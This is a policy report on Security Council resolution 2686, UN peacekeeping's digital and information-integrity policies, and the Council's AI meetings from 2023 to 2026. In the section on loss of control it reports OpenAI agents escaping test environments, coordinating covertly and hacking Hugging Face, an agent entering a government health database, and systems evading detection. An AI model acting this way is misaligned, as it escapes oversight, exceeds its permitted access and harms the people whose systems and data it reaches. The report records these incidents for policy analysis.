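Alice Wairimu Nderitu, the Secretary-General's Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide, gave the required briefing on 14 June 2024, the last day allowed. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), contains her account of what missions had done.

The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was monitoring hate speech across the country and had trained officials, journalists and religious leaders to counter it, especially around elections. Its station, Radio Okapi, broadcast a weekly programme of comic sketches about community conflict and political intolerance. The mission in South Sudan had set up a working group on information integrity and was preparing guidance on hate speech during elections. In Abyei, where few people have internet access, peacekeepers checked online media every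 day and gave community leaders VHF radios to pass on early warnings.

The missions in Cyprus and Lebanon had mainly corrected false claims about themselves, which is not what the Council had requested in paragraph 11. Among the political missions, the one in Libya worked with media outlets and social media platforms to counter abuse of women and activists, and the one in the Yemeni port of Hudaydah used digital tools to analyse public sentiment. Nderitu did not describe MINUSCA's work in the Central African Republic.

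She listed activities but no results, such as how many cases of hate speech the missions had found or an attack that monitoring had helped to prevent. It is also hard to tell how much of the work was due to the resolution. The mission in Lebanon had adopted its strategy on false information four months before the vote, and the UN's system-wide strategy on hate speech dated from 2019. Nderitu counted seven later Council resolutions that dealt with hate speech in particular countries or regions, including South Sudan and Libya, but earlier mandates had contained such language too.

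No speaker mentioned AI, although two members had held an Arria-formula meeting on AI and hate speech six months earlier. Nderitu came closest, arguing that social media business models often reward divisive and hateful material.

Several delegations used the meeting to raise their own disputes. Russia spoke at length about Ukraine's treatment of the Russian language and the Ukrainian Orthodox Church, Algeria about Gaza, and South Korea about the rubbish-filled balloons North Korea had been sending across the border. A year after the vote, members also still disagreed about what the resolution meant. Russia described it as an impetus for national strategies against extremism and said that state authorities play the decisive role in combating extremism, while the United States insisted that the resolution gave no licence to repress dissent.

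### Follow-up since 2024

Nderitu asked the Council to request more regular briefings. The Council does not appear to have done so, and no further briefing on the resolution seems to have taken place in 2025 or 2026. Security Council Report's *Briefing on the Implementation of Resolution 2686* (2024) also found no sign that the Secretary-General had sent any of the swift warnings expected of him in the first year.

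The resolution also lost one of its two advocates on the Council when the UAE's term ended in December 2023. The other, the UK, had always valued it mainly for its effect on religious freedom, as a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* indicates. Yet in May 2025, a British minister answered a question about religious freedom without mentioning the resolution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Religious Freedom* (2025). One short answer is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the lack of any new initiative in the Council.

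Paragraph 11's request to missions has no expiry date, so it still applies, but its force varies with each mission's mandate. The 2026 mandate for South Sudan no longer mentions hate speech, so the mission there has to do this work under its broader human-rights duties.

In 2023 the United States voted for Resolution 2686, which contains both "misinformation" and "disinformation", but as penholder it later kept both words out of the South Sudan mandate. A penholder can leave out even unanimously agreed language if its government changes position.

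Council members are willing to request regular reports on some related subjects. In June 2026 they unanimously adopted resolution 2823, on accountability for crimes against peacekeepers. According to Xinhua's *Security Council adopts resolution on accountability for crimes against UN peacekeepers* (2026), the resolution requires a senior official to follow the subject and annual reports on investigations and prosecutions, the first within 120 days. Investigations and prosecutions are easier to count than hate speech, and governments that send troops want to know what became of the cases. A proposal for regular reporting on AI would probably have a better chance if it covered incidents that missions could count.

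### Its value as a precedent

The UAE Mission to the UN (2023) called the resolution historic because, it said, the Council had never before recognised hate speech and extremism as contributing causes of conflict. This is true only of general statements, since the Council had condemned inciting broadcasts in Côte d'Ivoire in 2004. A general statement is still useful to anyone who wants to take a subject beyond particular missions. Several of the recommendations, including those on education and on condemning hate speech, apply to states at peace. France's vote is also encouraging, because France is a permanent member and supported the text despite thinking that part of the subject did not belong in the Council, perhaps because the text created no obligations.

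The resolution's agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", is a broad heading that the Council uses for many general subjects, including its first AI briefing. A sponsor can therefore bring in a new topic without creating an item for it, but using the heading does not mean that members regard the topic as a threat to the peace.

The resolution is weak evidence for the operational route. Its initiative came from two governments interested in religion, although several mandates had already included false information in 2022, a year before this general text. The sponsors added the experience of peacekeepers in one sentence of the preamble and in paragraph 10. The political effort did not come from the missions, but they supplied wording for the resolution and a means of carrying it out.

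The Council also asked for the follow-up briefing "in the context of situations" already on its agenda, and it relied on missions and other UN staff in those places for the information. If it used the same model for AI, it could recognise a worldwide danger in the resolution's first paragraph and then hear only about countries already in conflict. The briefing would not cover a dangerous system in a laboratory in a peaceful country, though the Secretary-General could raise it separately.

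## The digital transformation strategy and what missions do about digital threats

When the Security Council tells a mission to counter or investigate false information, it leaves the method to the UN Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. The Department of Peace Operations, which runs peacekeeping from New York, works mainly from two documents, neither of which needed a Council vote. The 2021 Strategy for the Digital Transformation of UN Peacekeeping covers all kinds of technology, and a December 2024 policy sets out what each part of a mission must do about false information and hate speech.

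### From surveillance drones to the 2021 strategy

For years, discussion of technology in peacekeeping was mostly about equipment. The drones that the Council specified in resolution 2098 (2013) were unarmed, and the mission in the DRC began flying them from the eastern city of Goma that December. In 2014 the UN appointed an expert panel on technology and innovation in peacekeeping, led by the former American official Jane Holl Lute. The panel concluded that missions often lacked tools that most armies and police forces considered essential.

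The 2021 strategy treated technology as both a tool and a danger. The heads of three UN departments began work on it in November 2020. UN Peacekeeping reports that the drafters held more than 100 consultations and asked an outside "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses, to judge whether the recommendations were relevant and feasible. Secretary-General António Guterres outlined the strategy to the Council on 18 August 2021, during India's debate on technology and peacekeeping. He said it would require "a shift in peacekeeping culture", according to UN Geneva's *UN launches strategy for digital transformation of peacekeeping* (2021).

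The Council called technology a "force multiplier" in the presidential statement it adopted at that debate (S/PRST/2021/17). This is a military term for anything that lets a force achieve more with the same number of people. A few hundred peacekeepers may be responsible for a very large area, and a drone or a shared database of incidents can help commanders decide where to send them. But the term only fits technology that the peacekeepers themselves use. The Council issued its general statement on false information against missions eleven months later, on Brazil's initiative.

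### The strategy's goals and principles

The strategy has four goals. Hansen and Miyashita (2021) describe the first two, which are to encourage innovation and to make better use of existing technology. For innovation, the strategy proposes a liaison function to put mission staff in touch with developers who might solve their problems. Better use of existing technology includes making sure different systems can exchange data.

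Computer Weekly summarises the third and fourth goals as understanding threats and using technology responsibly. Understanding threats includes estimating the likelihood of cyberattacks and taking an integrated approach to misinformation and hate speech. Responsible use requires clear ethical principles, particularly for data. UN Geneva adds that the UN must carry out human rights due diligence, a check for possible abuses, wherever a technology could cause harm.

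Twelve principles apply to all of this work. Missions may use the data they gather only to carry out their mandates, and they must respect UN rules on confidentiality and privacy. They should choose technology because they need it, not because someone offers it. The digital transformation strategy also warns that technology will not make up for fundamental operational or strategic problems. For instance, drone footage of militiamen approaching a village will not protect the villagers if the nearest troops are a day's drive away.

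The strategy groups disinformation, hate speech and cyberattacks together as challenges, along with armed groups' use of technology as a weapon. Kavanagh notes in *Unpacking Challenges and Threats in the Secretary-General's Strategy on the Digital Transformation* that experts inside and outside the UN had been giving similar warnings for several years.

Cyberattacks endanger missions differently from false stories, because an intruder in a mission's network might read next week's patrol plans or the names of villagers who warned the mission about an armed group. Computer Weekly reports that the strategy acknowledges this risk, which grows as missions use more digital technology.

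In the following years, the UN created a dedicated project, unit and policy for false information. The UN's *Overview of DTS Implementation Roadmap* (2023) describes three projects, which cover awareness of what is happening around a mission, technology for soldiers and police, and misinformation and disinformation. None was specifically about cyberattacks, perhaps because the UN's technology office already protected its networks. Peacekeepers were also encountering false stories every day. Watson's *Learning From What Works* (2025) describes disinformation as a particularly urgent digital challenge that reaches people through social media, WhatsApp, radio and local newspapers.

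### The unit, the tools and the work in missions

The department created its Information Integrity Unit in 2023. The unit, based in New York, writes guidance, tracks trends across missions, helps individual missions with monitoring and analysis, and trains staff to investigate online sources. For most peacekeepers, though, training on information integrity is brief. The lesson in United Nations' *Strategic Communication and Information Integrity* (2025), part of the UN's standard training material, can be as short as 45 minutes and must also cover how missions communicate with the public.

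The unit and the UN's technology office have been developing a platform called Monitoring and Analysis of the Information Environment (MAIE). Alejandro Murillo, then an intern with the unit, wrote that it would take in raw data from radio and from sites such as X, Facebook and YouTube, then use AI to identify harmful narratives and inauthentic behaviour, such as networks of fake accounts. The UN intends to adapt it to each mission's surroundings and use it alongside commercial tools.

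MAIE will probably be weakest where conversations are private. A platform can collect little about a rumour in a closed WhatsApp group until somebody repeats it in public. Murillo also notes that harmful information often still travels by word of mouth and radio. The UN has a separate tool, Unite Wave, for monitoring radio. The missions in Cyprus and the Central African Republic are developing AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps of a task without a person directing each one.

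Mandates do not mention AI, but the department's guidance has begun to. In July 2026 the department issued a standard operating procedure on the use of AI-generated audiovisual content, the only guidance document on UN Peacekeeping's information-integrity page with AI in its title.

*Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025), a background paper, says that budget pressure may lead the UN to ask its digital and information-integrity teams to introduce new tools faster to save money. It also describes considerable opportunity for using AI in analysis. Software can sort far more posts than a person can read, but it cannot replace meeting in person with a village elder who believes the mission is arming the enemy.

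Much of the missions' work on digital threats is ordinary training and outreach. Global Issues' *Building a digital army*, a UN News report from 2023, describes a workshop in Kinshasa where the mission in the DRC helped teach 30 young people to recognise false stories and answer them with videos made on their phones. In early June 2023, the mission in Mali held a festival for bloggers in Mopti that drew nearly 400 people. The Malian government withdrew its consent to the mission the same month.

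In Abyei, the mission launched an internet radio station, Voice of Peace, to counter hate speech and false stories, although few people there have internet access. The station could still influence people who are offline, because those who are online often pass on what they learn to their neighbours, and relatives abroad can influence opinion at home. The number of listeners would be weak evidence that the station had prevented violence.

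### A false rumour under the 2024 policy

The UN Department of Peace Operations' main instructions are in *Information Integrity in Peacekeeping Settings* (2024), a policy that took effect on 16 December 2024. Peacekeeping missions must follow it, though each can adapt it to its mandate, size and resources. The department based it partly on Security Council resolutions, including resolution 2686, and partly on requests from the General Assembly. In 2022 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a framework to address misinformation and disinformation. In 2023 its Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations (C34) asked for monitoring and reporting, and for adequate resources and expertise.

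Under the policy, a mission can address false information even if its mandate does not mention it, because false information affects staff safety and the mission's other tasks. The mandate clauses therefore matter less to daily work than the negotiations over them suggest. If the Council deleted every reference to disinformation from a mandate, the mission would lose political support and perhaps money for this work, but could continue it.

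Suppose the false story about weapons in the food lorries returns, now with a recording in which a UN officer seems to admit it. Under the policy, the mission should already have mapped how people in the area get their news, including which radio stations they hear, who owns those stations and who uses which social media. Suppose it has found that most families listen to one community station and that traders rely on their phones.

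A community liaison assistant, a mission employee who keeps in touch with local people, hears the story at the market. The same morning, the strategic communications team finds the recording on Facebook during its daily check of online media. Both reports go to the Joint Operations Centre, which compiles the mission's regular reports. Because the story could endanger staff, the communications team also flags it to the UN's security department for action and informs the head of mission and the force commander.

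The head of mission, or the chief of staff acting for them, decides which office will analyse the story in depth. This would often be the Joint Mission Analysis Centre, where civilian and uniformed staff study threats. The analysts consider the actors, their behaviour and the content, which the policy calls the "ABC" framework. Suppose they find that 40 new accounts posted the recording with identical text within ten minutes, and that the first of them had often posted an armed group's announcements.

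The analysts would probably conclude from this pattern that the group was spreading disinformation. The policy treats inauthentic behaviour as a sign of manipulation and of intent to do harm, which analysts can use when they have no direct evidence of what the author intended. The sign is imperfect because an armed group can lie openly from its official account, and someone who sincerely believes a story can use fake accounts to spread it.

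The analysts must also assess the possible harm, which the policy divides into six types: physical, economic, societal or political, psychological, social or cultural, and operational. They consider how likely each type is and whether the mandate allows the mission to act. Imminent threats to people come first, so a crowd on its way to stop the lorries would take priority over a joke about the mission's spokesperson, even if far more people had seen the joke.

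A working group then agrees on the response and proposes it to the mission's leaders. The chief of staff normally convenes this group of military, police, human rights, political, security and communications staff. In a fast-moving crisis, a smaller group can coordinate the work. The head of mission is ultimately accountable for what the mission does. The senior UN security official is separately responsible for protecting staff, as is the most senior officer of the troops and police for protecting them, so the convoy could change its route before the working group finishes its discussion.

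The policy advises missions to combine several responses. The mission might broadcast a correction on the community station in the local language and invite elders to inspect the lorries before they leave. Its political staff could press the armed group to withdraw the story. The communications team could report the fake accounts to Facebook, keep a record and inform New York, but Facebook would decide under its own rules whether to remove them.

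Afterwards, the mission has to find out whether any of this worked. It might compare the number of roadblocks before and after the correction, because the policy treats restrictions on movement as a possible sign of weakening consent. It could also commission an opinion survey if it had the money. The policy warns against relying on "vanity metrics", which look impressive but are little help in judging whether a response worked.

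It also warns against machine-generated sentiment analysis, in which software estimates whether posts are favourable or hostile. The UN Department of Peace Operations' short guide to the policy, *Responses, Evaluation and Reporting on the Information Environment* (2025), repeats the warning. Fake accounts distort what appears online, so the tone of posts may change even when local opinion has not. The UN mission in Hudaydah was nonetheless analysing sentiment with digital tools in 2024. Using MAIE is compatible with the warning if staff treat its results as leads to check and not as measurements of opinion.

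### What missions may not do

The policy's main human-rights limit, which follows the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, is that speech should not be restricted only because it is false. The mission could contradict the shopkeeper who forwarded the story about the lorries, but it should not ask the police to arrest them for being wrong.

Incitement is different, because the Covenant requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. If a preacher used the rumour to urge listeners to attack the ethnic group living near the food depot, the mission could apply the Rabat test, a UN standard from 2012 for judging whether speech amounts to incitement. The test considers:

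- the social and political context
- the speaker's status
- the speaker's intent to incite an audience against a target group
- the content and form of the speech
- how widely it spread
- how likely and imminent the harm is

If the sermon met this standard, staff would refer it to the mission's human rights office, and the mission would press for an impartial investigation and for bringing those responsible to justice.

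International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, restricts deception even less. It does not explicitly prohibit propaganda or disinformation, though it does prohibit threats meant to terrorise civilians and orders to attack them. The armed group's story about the lorries might therefore not violate it unless the group also used the story to incite an attack. Missions have to rely on persuasion to counter most false stories.

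The policy also requires missions to acknowledge their own mistakes. Staff who dismissed accurate criticism as disinformation would be breaking the policy, and would probably help later false stories spread. Missions may only gather monitoring data for safety and security. They may not work clandestinely, which the policy defines as concealing an activity because it is illicit or inconsistent with the UN's legal framework, principles, policies or mandates.

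The policy also allows a method that is hard to reconcile with this openness. Missions may ask influencers, religious leaders and other local figures to contradict a false story, including through "non branded messaging", which presumably means messages without the UN's name. Yet the policy's definition of inauthentic behaviour includes coordinated activity intended to mislead people about where content came from. A religious leader who gives a sincere opinion about the lorries deceives nobody, but if the mission wrote the statement and the leader hid that, listeners who found out would have good reason to distrust both.

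The department's policy contains little about AI itself. It lists AI-generated content among several digital tactics, along with fake accounts and fake news sites, but has no separate step for testing whether a recording is synthetic. Like the mandates, it therefore gives staff no particular reason to find out whether AI was involved.

The policy requires the department to develop standard indicators of false information and hate speech for the database in which missions record incidents. One indicator could record whether analysts suspected that material was synthetic, and how confident they were. The department could add this indicator without a Council decision, and the policy is due for review in December 2026.

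A more immediate problem is staff, because the policy gives duties to many offices but tells each mission to identify the people and equipment itself. The problem is worse in missions that are closing, which are losing both staff and money. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *10 Key Steps For Addressing Misinformation, Disinformation and Hate Speech* (2026) warns that false stories pose a growing risk while a mission is closing and can put pressure on the withdrawal. It asks missions and the UN agencies that remain in the country to set aside staff and money to address them.

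### Cybersecurity as a possible mission task

In 2024 El-Ghassim Wane, a former head of the UN mission in Mali, and the scholars Paul D. Williams and Ai Kihara-Hunt wrote an independent study of future peacekeeping for the department. They set out 30 possible models for missions and included cybersecurity among the tasks the UN might take on. This went further than the 2021 strategy, which mainly aimed to help existing missions use technology and withstand digital threats. Under the proposal, the Council could send a mission partly to help a country deal with cyber threats.

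The proposal had a mixed reception. It has some logic because a cyberattack on a hospital or an election commission can endanger civilians or a peace process, and a fragile state may have few specialists to deal with it. But a mission defending a government's network would need access that many governments would hesitate to give foreign staff. The mission would also have to protect its impartiality if the government used that network to watch its opponents.

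The UN would also have to find people to do the work. It can ask states for infantry battalions, but cybersecurity specialists are scarce, and they could do much of the job from another country. A small team of civilian advisers might be easier to provide and would not need a peacekeeping mission.

### The 2026 review of peace operations

In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to review all forms of UN peace operations. United Nations' *Action 21(b)* gives 31 May 2026 as the deadline for the report. According to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations* (2026), the Secretary-General submitted the report (A/80/798-S/2026/600) on 20 August 2026 and presented it to the Assembly on 26 August. But Institute for Security Studies' *UN peace operations review may struggle to deliver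 for Africa* (2026) calls it "the 22 July report", possibly because the document is dated earlier than its release. The UN's date is the better publication date to use.

The report has 15 priorities and 47 recommendations. Guterres told the Assembly that the UN must make missions better prepared and more resilient by closing gaps in technology and capability. He also called for more mobile missions and for the safety of field staff. He treated technology mainly as equipment that missions need and often lack, which is close to the 2021 approach.

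Guterres mentioned AI in connection with autonomous weapons, as one of several changes in the nature of conflict. He did not mention disinformation, according to the automatic transcript in the UN General Assembly's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*. But Rwanda, a large contributor of troops and police, told the meeting that misinformation, disinformation and hate speech were making conflicts more complex. Australia called for emerging technologies to be deployed faster, safely and responsibly. Morocco, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members provide most peacekeepers, welcomed the emphasis on closing the technology gap.

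Other parts of the review could affect digital work more than its recommendation on technology. Guterres wants missions to concentrate on politics, security and, where the Council has assigned it, the protection of civilians, while other UN bodies take over more of the longer-term programmes. Monitoring rumours that threaten a convoy would fit easily into that narrower role. Workshops that teach teenagers to recognise false stories might pass to a UN agency, and a cybersecurity mission would be harder to justify.

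The review may change little. *A Start, Not an End* (Chen, 2026) criticises it for defending existing approaches and for providing no timetable or process for follow-up. The Institute for Security Studies notes that a new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027 and may have other priorities. France told the Assembly that the Council would soon consider the report, so Council members will have another chance to decide whether closing the technology gap requires only better equipment or also more people to deal with digital threats.

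## The Council's own debates on AI, 2023 to 2026

While missions were dealing with false information under mandates that do not name AI, several governments asked the Council to discuss AI directly. They could do this without linking it to a mission or conflict, because the member holding the monthly presidency can usually choose the subject of a "signature event", and any member can convene an Arria-formula meeting.

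The table lists the main meetings. At a briefing, unlike an open debate, the speakers are mostly invited experts and the Council's own members.

| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Briefing | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting | AI's impact on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | Briefing | AI and the maintenance of peace and security |
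| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate | AI and international peace and security |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing | AI and international security, especially the most advanced systems |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change |

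### Peacekeeping and wider dangers in the early meetings

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired it. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the United States opposed using AI for censorship or repression.

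At the Council's first meeting on AI, peacekeeping came up as a field in which AI could be useful. Secretary-General Guterres said AI could help the UN identify patterns of violence and monitor ceasefires. But he also spoke about much wider dangers, and asked states to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that kill without human control. Zeng Yi, an invited expert from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raised the possibility of human extinction. The Council therefore heard about broader AI risks without any mission having reported them.

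The Arria-formula meeting of December 2023 was closer to the missions' work. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names Albania and the UAE as the organisers. The UAE had co-sponsored resolution 2686 on hate speech six months earlier, so it was well placed to connect that text with AI. But both organisers left the Council at the end of the month, and the meeting produced no text for others to take up.

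The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Guterres again described AI as useful in the field, for example in clearing landmines, and warned against giving it a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Mine clearance would interest the head of almost any mission in a mined country, but the use of AI in nuclear decisions is a broader risk that no mission could do anything about.

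South Korea had planned another briefing for September 2025 but held an open debate instead, with its president, Lee Jae Myung, in the chair. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the expected briefers as Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University. Bengio drew on an international report on AI safety. The summary in United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* records three groups of risks that he considered relevant to the Council:

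- loss of human control over AI
- malicious use in biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation
- a concentration of economic, political or military power

Disinformation was the only item on this list that missions already handled. Bengio treated it as one of several misuses of AI, while the mandates treat it as a danger to a particular mission or population.

Lee called for new governance structures, according to *AI on the Agenda*, a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation. The centre's article *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that many developing countries were more concerned about being left behind. It also says that speakers pointed to benefits for the Council's work, such as AI-enhanced surveillance that helps peacekeepers protect civilians.

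Speakers in these meetings discussed peacekeepers mainly as possible users of AI, much as speakers had in India's 2021 debate on technology. Burundi's request in September 2025 for an AI dimension in mandates was unusual because it would have given missions work to do on a point made in a general debate.

### The 2024 statement on science

Switzerland, an elected member in 2023 and 2024, made the most direct attempt to get the Council to produce a general text on new technology. It began in May 2024 with an Arria-formula meeting called "Unlocking the Potential of Science for Peace and Security". In October, as Council president, it convened a formal briefing on "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security". Security Council Report's *Technologies* gives both titles.

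On 21 October, the day of the briefing, the Council adopted a presidential statement that Switzerland had drafted (S/PRST/2024/6). All 15 members had to agree to it, so each could insist on changes. During the negotiations, members cut the references to peace operations, expert advice and "anticipating" developments. Switzerland kept "anticipating" in the title of the meeting because the presidency largely controls the title.

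The deleted reference to peace operations would have given penholders agreed language linking missions to scientific change, which they could have copied into mandates. Expert advice, also cut, would have helped members judge technical claims that few of their diplomats can assess. The loss of "anticipating" matters most for broader AI risks, because the Council would have to act on many of them before anyone had been harmed. If it waited for an engineered disease to spread or an AI system to escape its developers' control, it would probably be too late to do much.

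The draft had combined the two routes by covering both missions and future technology. The reference to missions did not make the rest easier to accept and was itself dropped, even though all 15 members had agreed to a statement on technology for peacekeepers three years earlier. Members were still willing to discuss the connection. Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, a machine-generated summary of the briefing, has a passage on science in conflict prevention and peacekeeping.

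A possible explanation is that a government may welcome better drones for peacekeepers but resist a sentence that others could later quote to bring technology in general into mandates, though this is a guess about motives. This was only one negotiation, but it is evidence that adding peacekeeping to a text on technology does not make the whole text uncontroversial. A sponsor might do better to seek a reference to AI in one mandate first and a general statement later.

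On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with Denmark, France and Greece that went further than the full Council had. The four members promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's responsibilities, meaning that they would keep following the subject. All 15 members had not been able to agree on that verb. The four also called AI an enabler of cyber and information threats and urged states to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks".

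The Stimson Center reasonably welcomes the statement because it keeps the subject open for discussion without taking a position on who should govern AI. But the statement is not a Council text, so drafters cannot cite it as agreed language. It also committed only its four signatories, one of which left the Council the same day.

### The practical dialogue and the counter-terrorism text

In its March 2026 study of technology, Security Council Report called the Council's engagement "limited, fragmented, and politically contested". It recommended an informal expert group and an initiative for members to make voluntary commitments. It also suggested a technology aide-memoire, a reference document in which the UN Secretariat would track agreed language.

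The Council returned to AI on 2 September with an informal interactive dialogue, a private meeting to which members can invite outside participants. The meeting focused on practical uses of AI in conflict prevention and resolution, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a report that New York University's Center on International Cooperation published a week later. Members who disagree about governing AI can still discuss whether it might help a mediator or improve early warning of an attack.

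The centre found that Council members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries, and that they have not worked out how AI bears on an Article 39 determination. It judged that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a new subsidiary body or agenda item, so it proposed using existing tools better, for instance by holding recurring briefings on AI.

On 11 September the Council marked 25 years since the 2001 attacks with a meeting on counter-terrorism. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report from that day, the briefers were expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Members were also due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over references to specific groups and over language on new technology.

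The UN News report does not confirm the adoption or give the wording, so this statement cannot yet count as a Council text on AI. Even if it names AI, it would concern terrorists' use of the technology, and the Council had already adopted phrases such as "new and emerging technologies" on that subject. The disputed language suggests that technology can be contentious even in a text on terrorism, where members have long been able to agree.

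### Loss of control reaches the Council

As Council president in September 2026, France convened a ministerial briefing on the 23rd about the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Speakers at earlier meetings had raised those risks, but only among many others.

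The timing of the Council meeting helped. In July, a group of AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions by themselves) built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The UN's scientific panel on AI published an account of the incident as the General Assembly's session opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

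These cases are closer to the broader AI risks than anything in the mandates. The agents caused harm outside any war, and no mission could have reported on them. The incidents became known through the scientific panel and a national government.

Bengio, by then co-chair of the scientific panel, told the Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI.

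Three company heads spoke as well. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to verify one another's commitments and a system for notifying them of AI incidents that affect global security.

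Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company the agents had hacked, was more worried about a few companies and countries keeping powerful AI to themselves. He suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do, and warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery. His preference for open-source tools is hard to combine with strict licensing, so the Council did not hear one consistent technical programme that it could have adopted.

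Most of these proposals would need agreements between governments or new technical bodies, which a Council resolution could encourage but not replace. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons comes closest to something the Council has done before. In resolution 1540 (2004), the Council used Chapter VII to require every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups.

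France argued that the subject was within the Council's responsibilities because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to draw up rules together within the UN, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026). According to the same report, China called for equal attention to development and security, and Russia insisted that each state should decide on its own controls.

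Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the idea of constraining AI through a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Less than two years earlier, the United States had convened the Council on AI. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since a country can discuss AI without accepting UN rules for it, but the change of administration clearly altered what the US government wanted from such meetings.

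Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the company leaders' warnings. Britain had brought AI to the Council in 2023, but it planned to do the detailed work elsewhere. Miliband promised to pursue a single set of global safety standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

The press accounts of the meeting, including Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), focus on systems that might improve themselves and escape human control. They report no discussion of peacekeeping. About three years after the first AI briefing, a permanent member holding the presidency had brought these dangers to the Council by itself, without needing to start from disinformation in peacekeeping mandates. The mandates' coverage of disinformation had still not led them to mention AI.

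### An expert group and a debate in November

On 29 October the Council held an open debate on emerging technology and maritime security. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the UN News report on the debate, describes cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks as changing the threats to shipping. Maritime security had been a thematic subject since 2021, so members were adding technology to a topic they already discussed.

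On 18 November a new informal expert group held its first meeting. Its subject is technology, peace and security. In March, Security Council Report had proposed a group with almost the same name to support more regular attention to technology and bring it into the Council's existing agenda items. Those items could include the countries where missions work.

Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report of 24 November, gives the group's name and first meeting date but not its convener, participants or programme. The group may not have adopted the whole March proposal. The word "technology" could cover drones, satellites and cyberattacks as well as AI, and frontier AI might get little of the group's time.

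Attendance matters especially because informal expert groups are voluntary. If China, Russia and the United States stay away, the others can learn from experts and prepare questions for mandate negotiations but will not find out what those three would accept. The group's creation is consistent with the Center on International Cooperation's judgement about a new subsidiary body, since an informal group needs much less agreement.

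Six days after the group met, the Council held its open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. According to an early version of the UN News report, which allAfrica (2026) republished, members would also consider how new tools could strengthen early warning, mediation and peacekeeping. Guterres covered a much wider range of subjects in his speech, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes in detail.

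He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems and on methods of evaluating and verifying their risks. He also asked them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing those risks, with independent oversight, and to hold the companies that build the systems accountable. He then turned to three dangers for peace and security: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehood, and an uncontrolled race between companies and states.

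On the first, he said that only human beings should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and he repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, for which his original deadline was 2026. The week before the debate, about 100 countries in Geneva had tried and failed to open negotiations on such a treaty.

Guterres said that AI had already fuelled polarisation and weakened trust in political processes, and that parties cannot make peace if they cannot agree on what is real. He wanted technology companies to detect campaigns that incite violence and people to defuse tensions in person. Mission staff already do this when they take a rumour to village elders. He had not mentioned disinformation when he presented his review of peace operations in August.

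Guterres's speech covered both conflict-zone harms and broader AI risks, as Switzerland had tried to do in 2024, but it did not need anyone else's agreement. He also assigned them to different UN bodies. He pointed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel, which the General Assembly had set up in August 2025, for common baselines and risk evaluation. He said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technology from destabilising international peace. That duty could justify a debate on almost any AI danger between states, but he did not ask the Council to write the technical rules.

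### Decisions

As of early December 2026, the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution specifically on AI or made an Article 39 determination about it. Its clearest formal results on technology in general are the 2021 presidential statement on technology and peacekeeping and the 2024 presidential statement on science. As of March 2026, Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies* listed only the 2024 statement among its selected presidential statements. Security Council Report's compilation of agreed language from the same month has no entry that names AI, so the 2024 statement probably does not name it.

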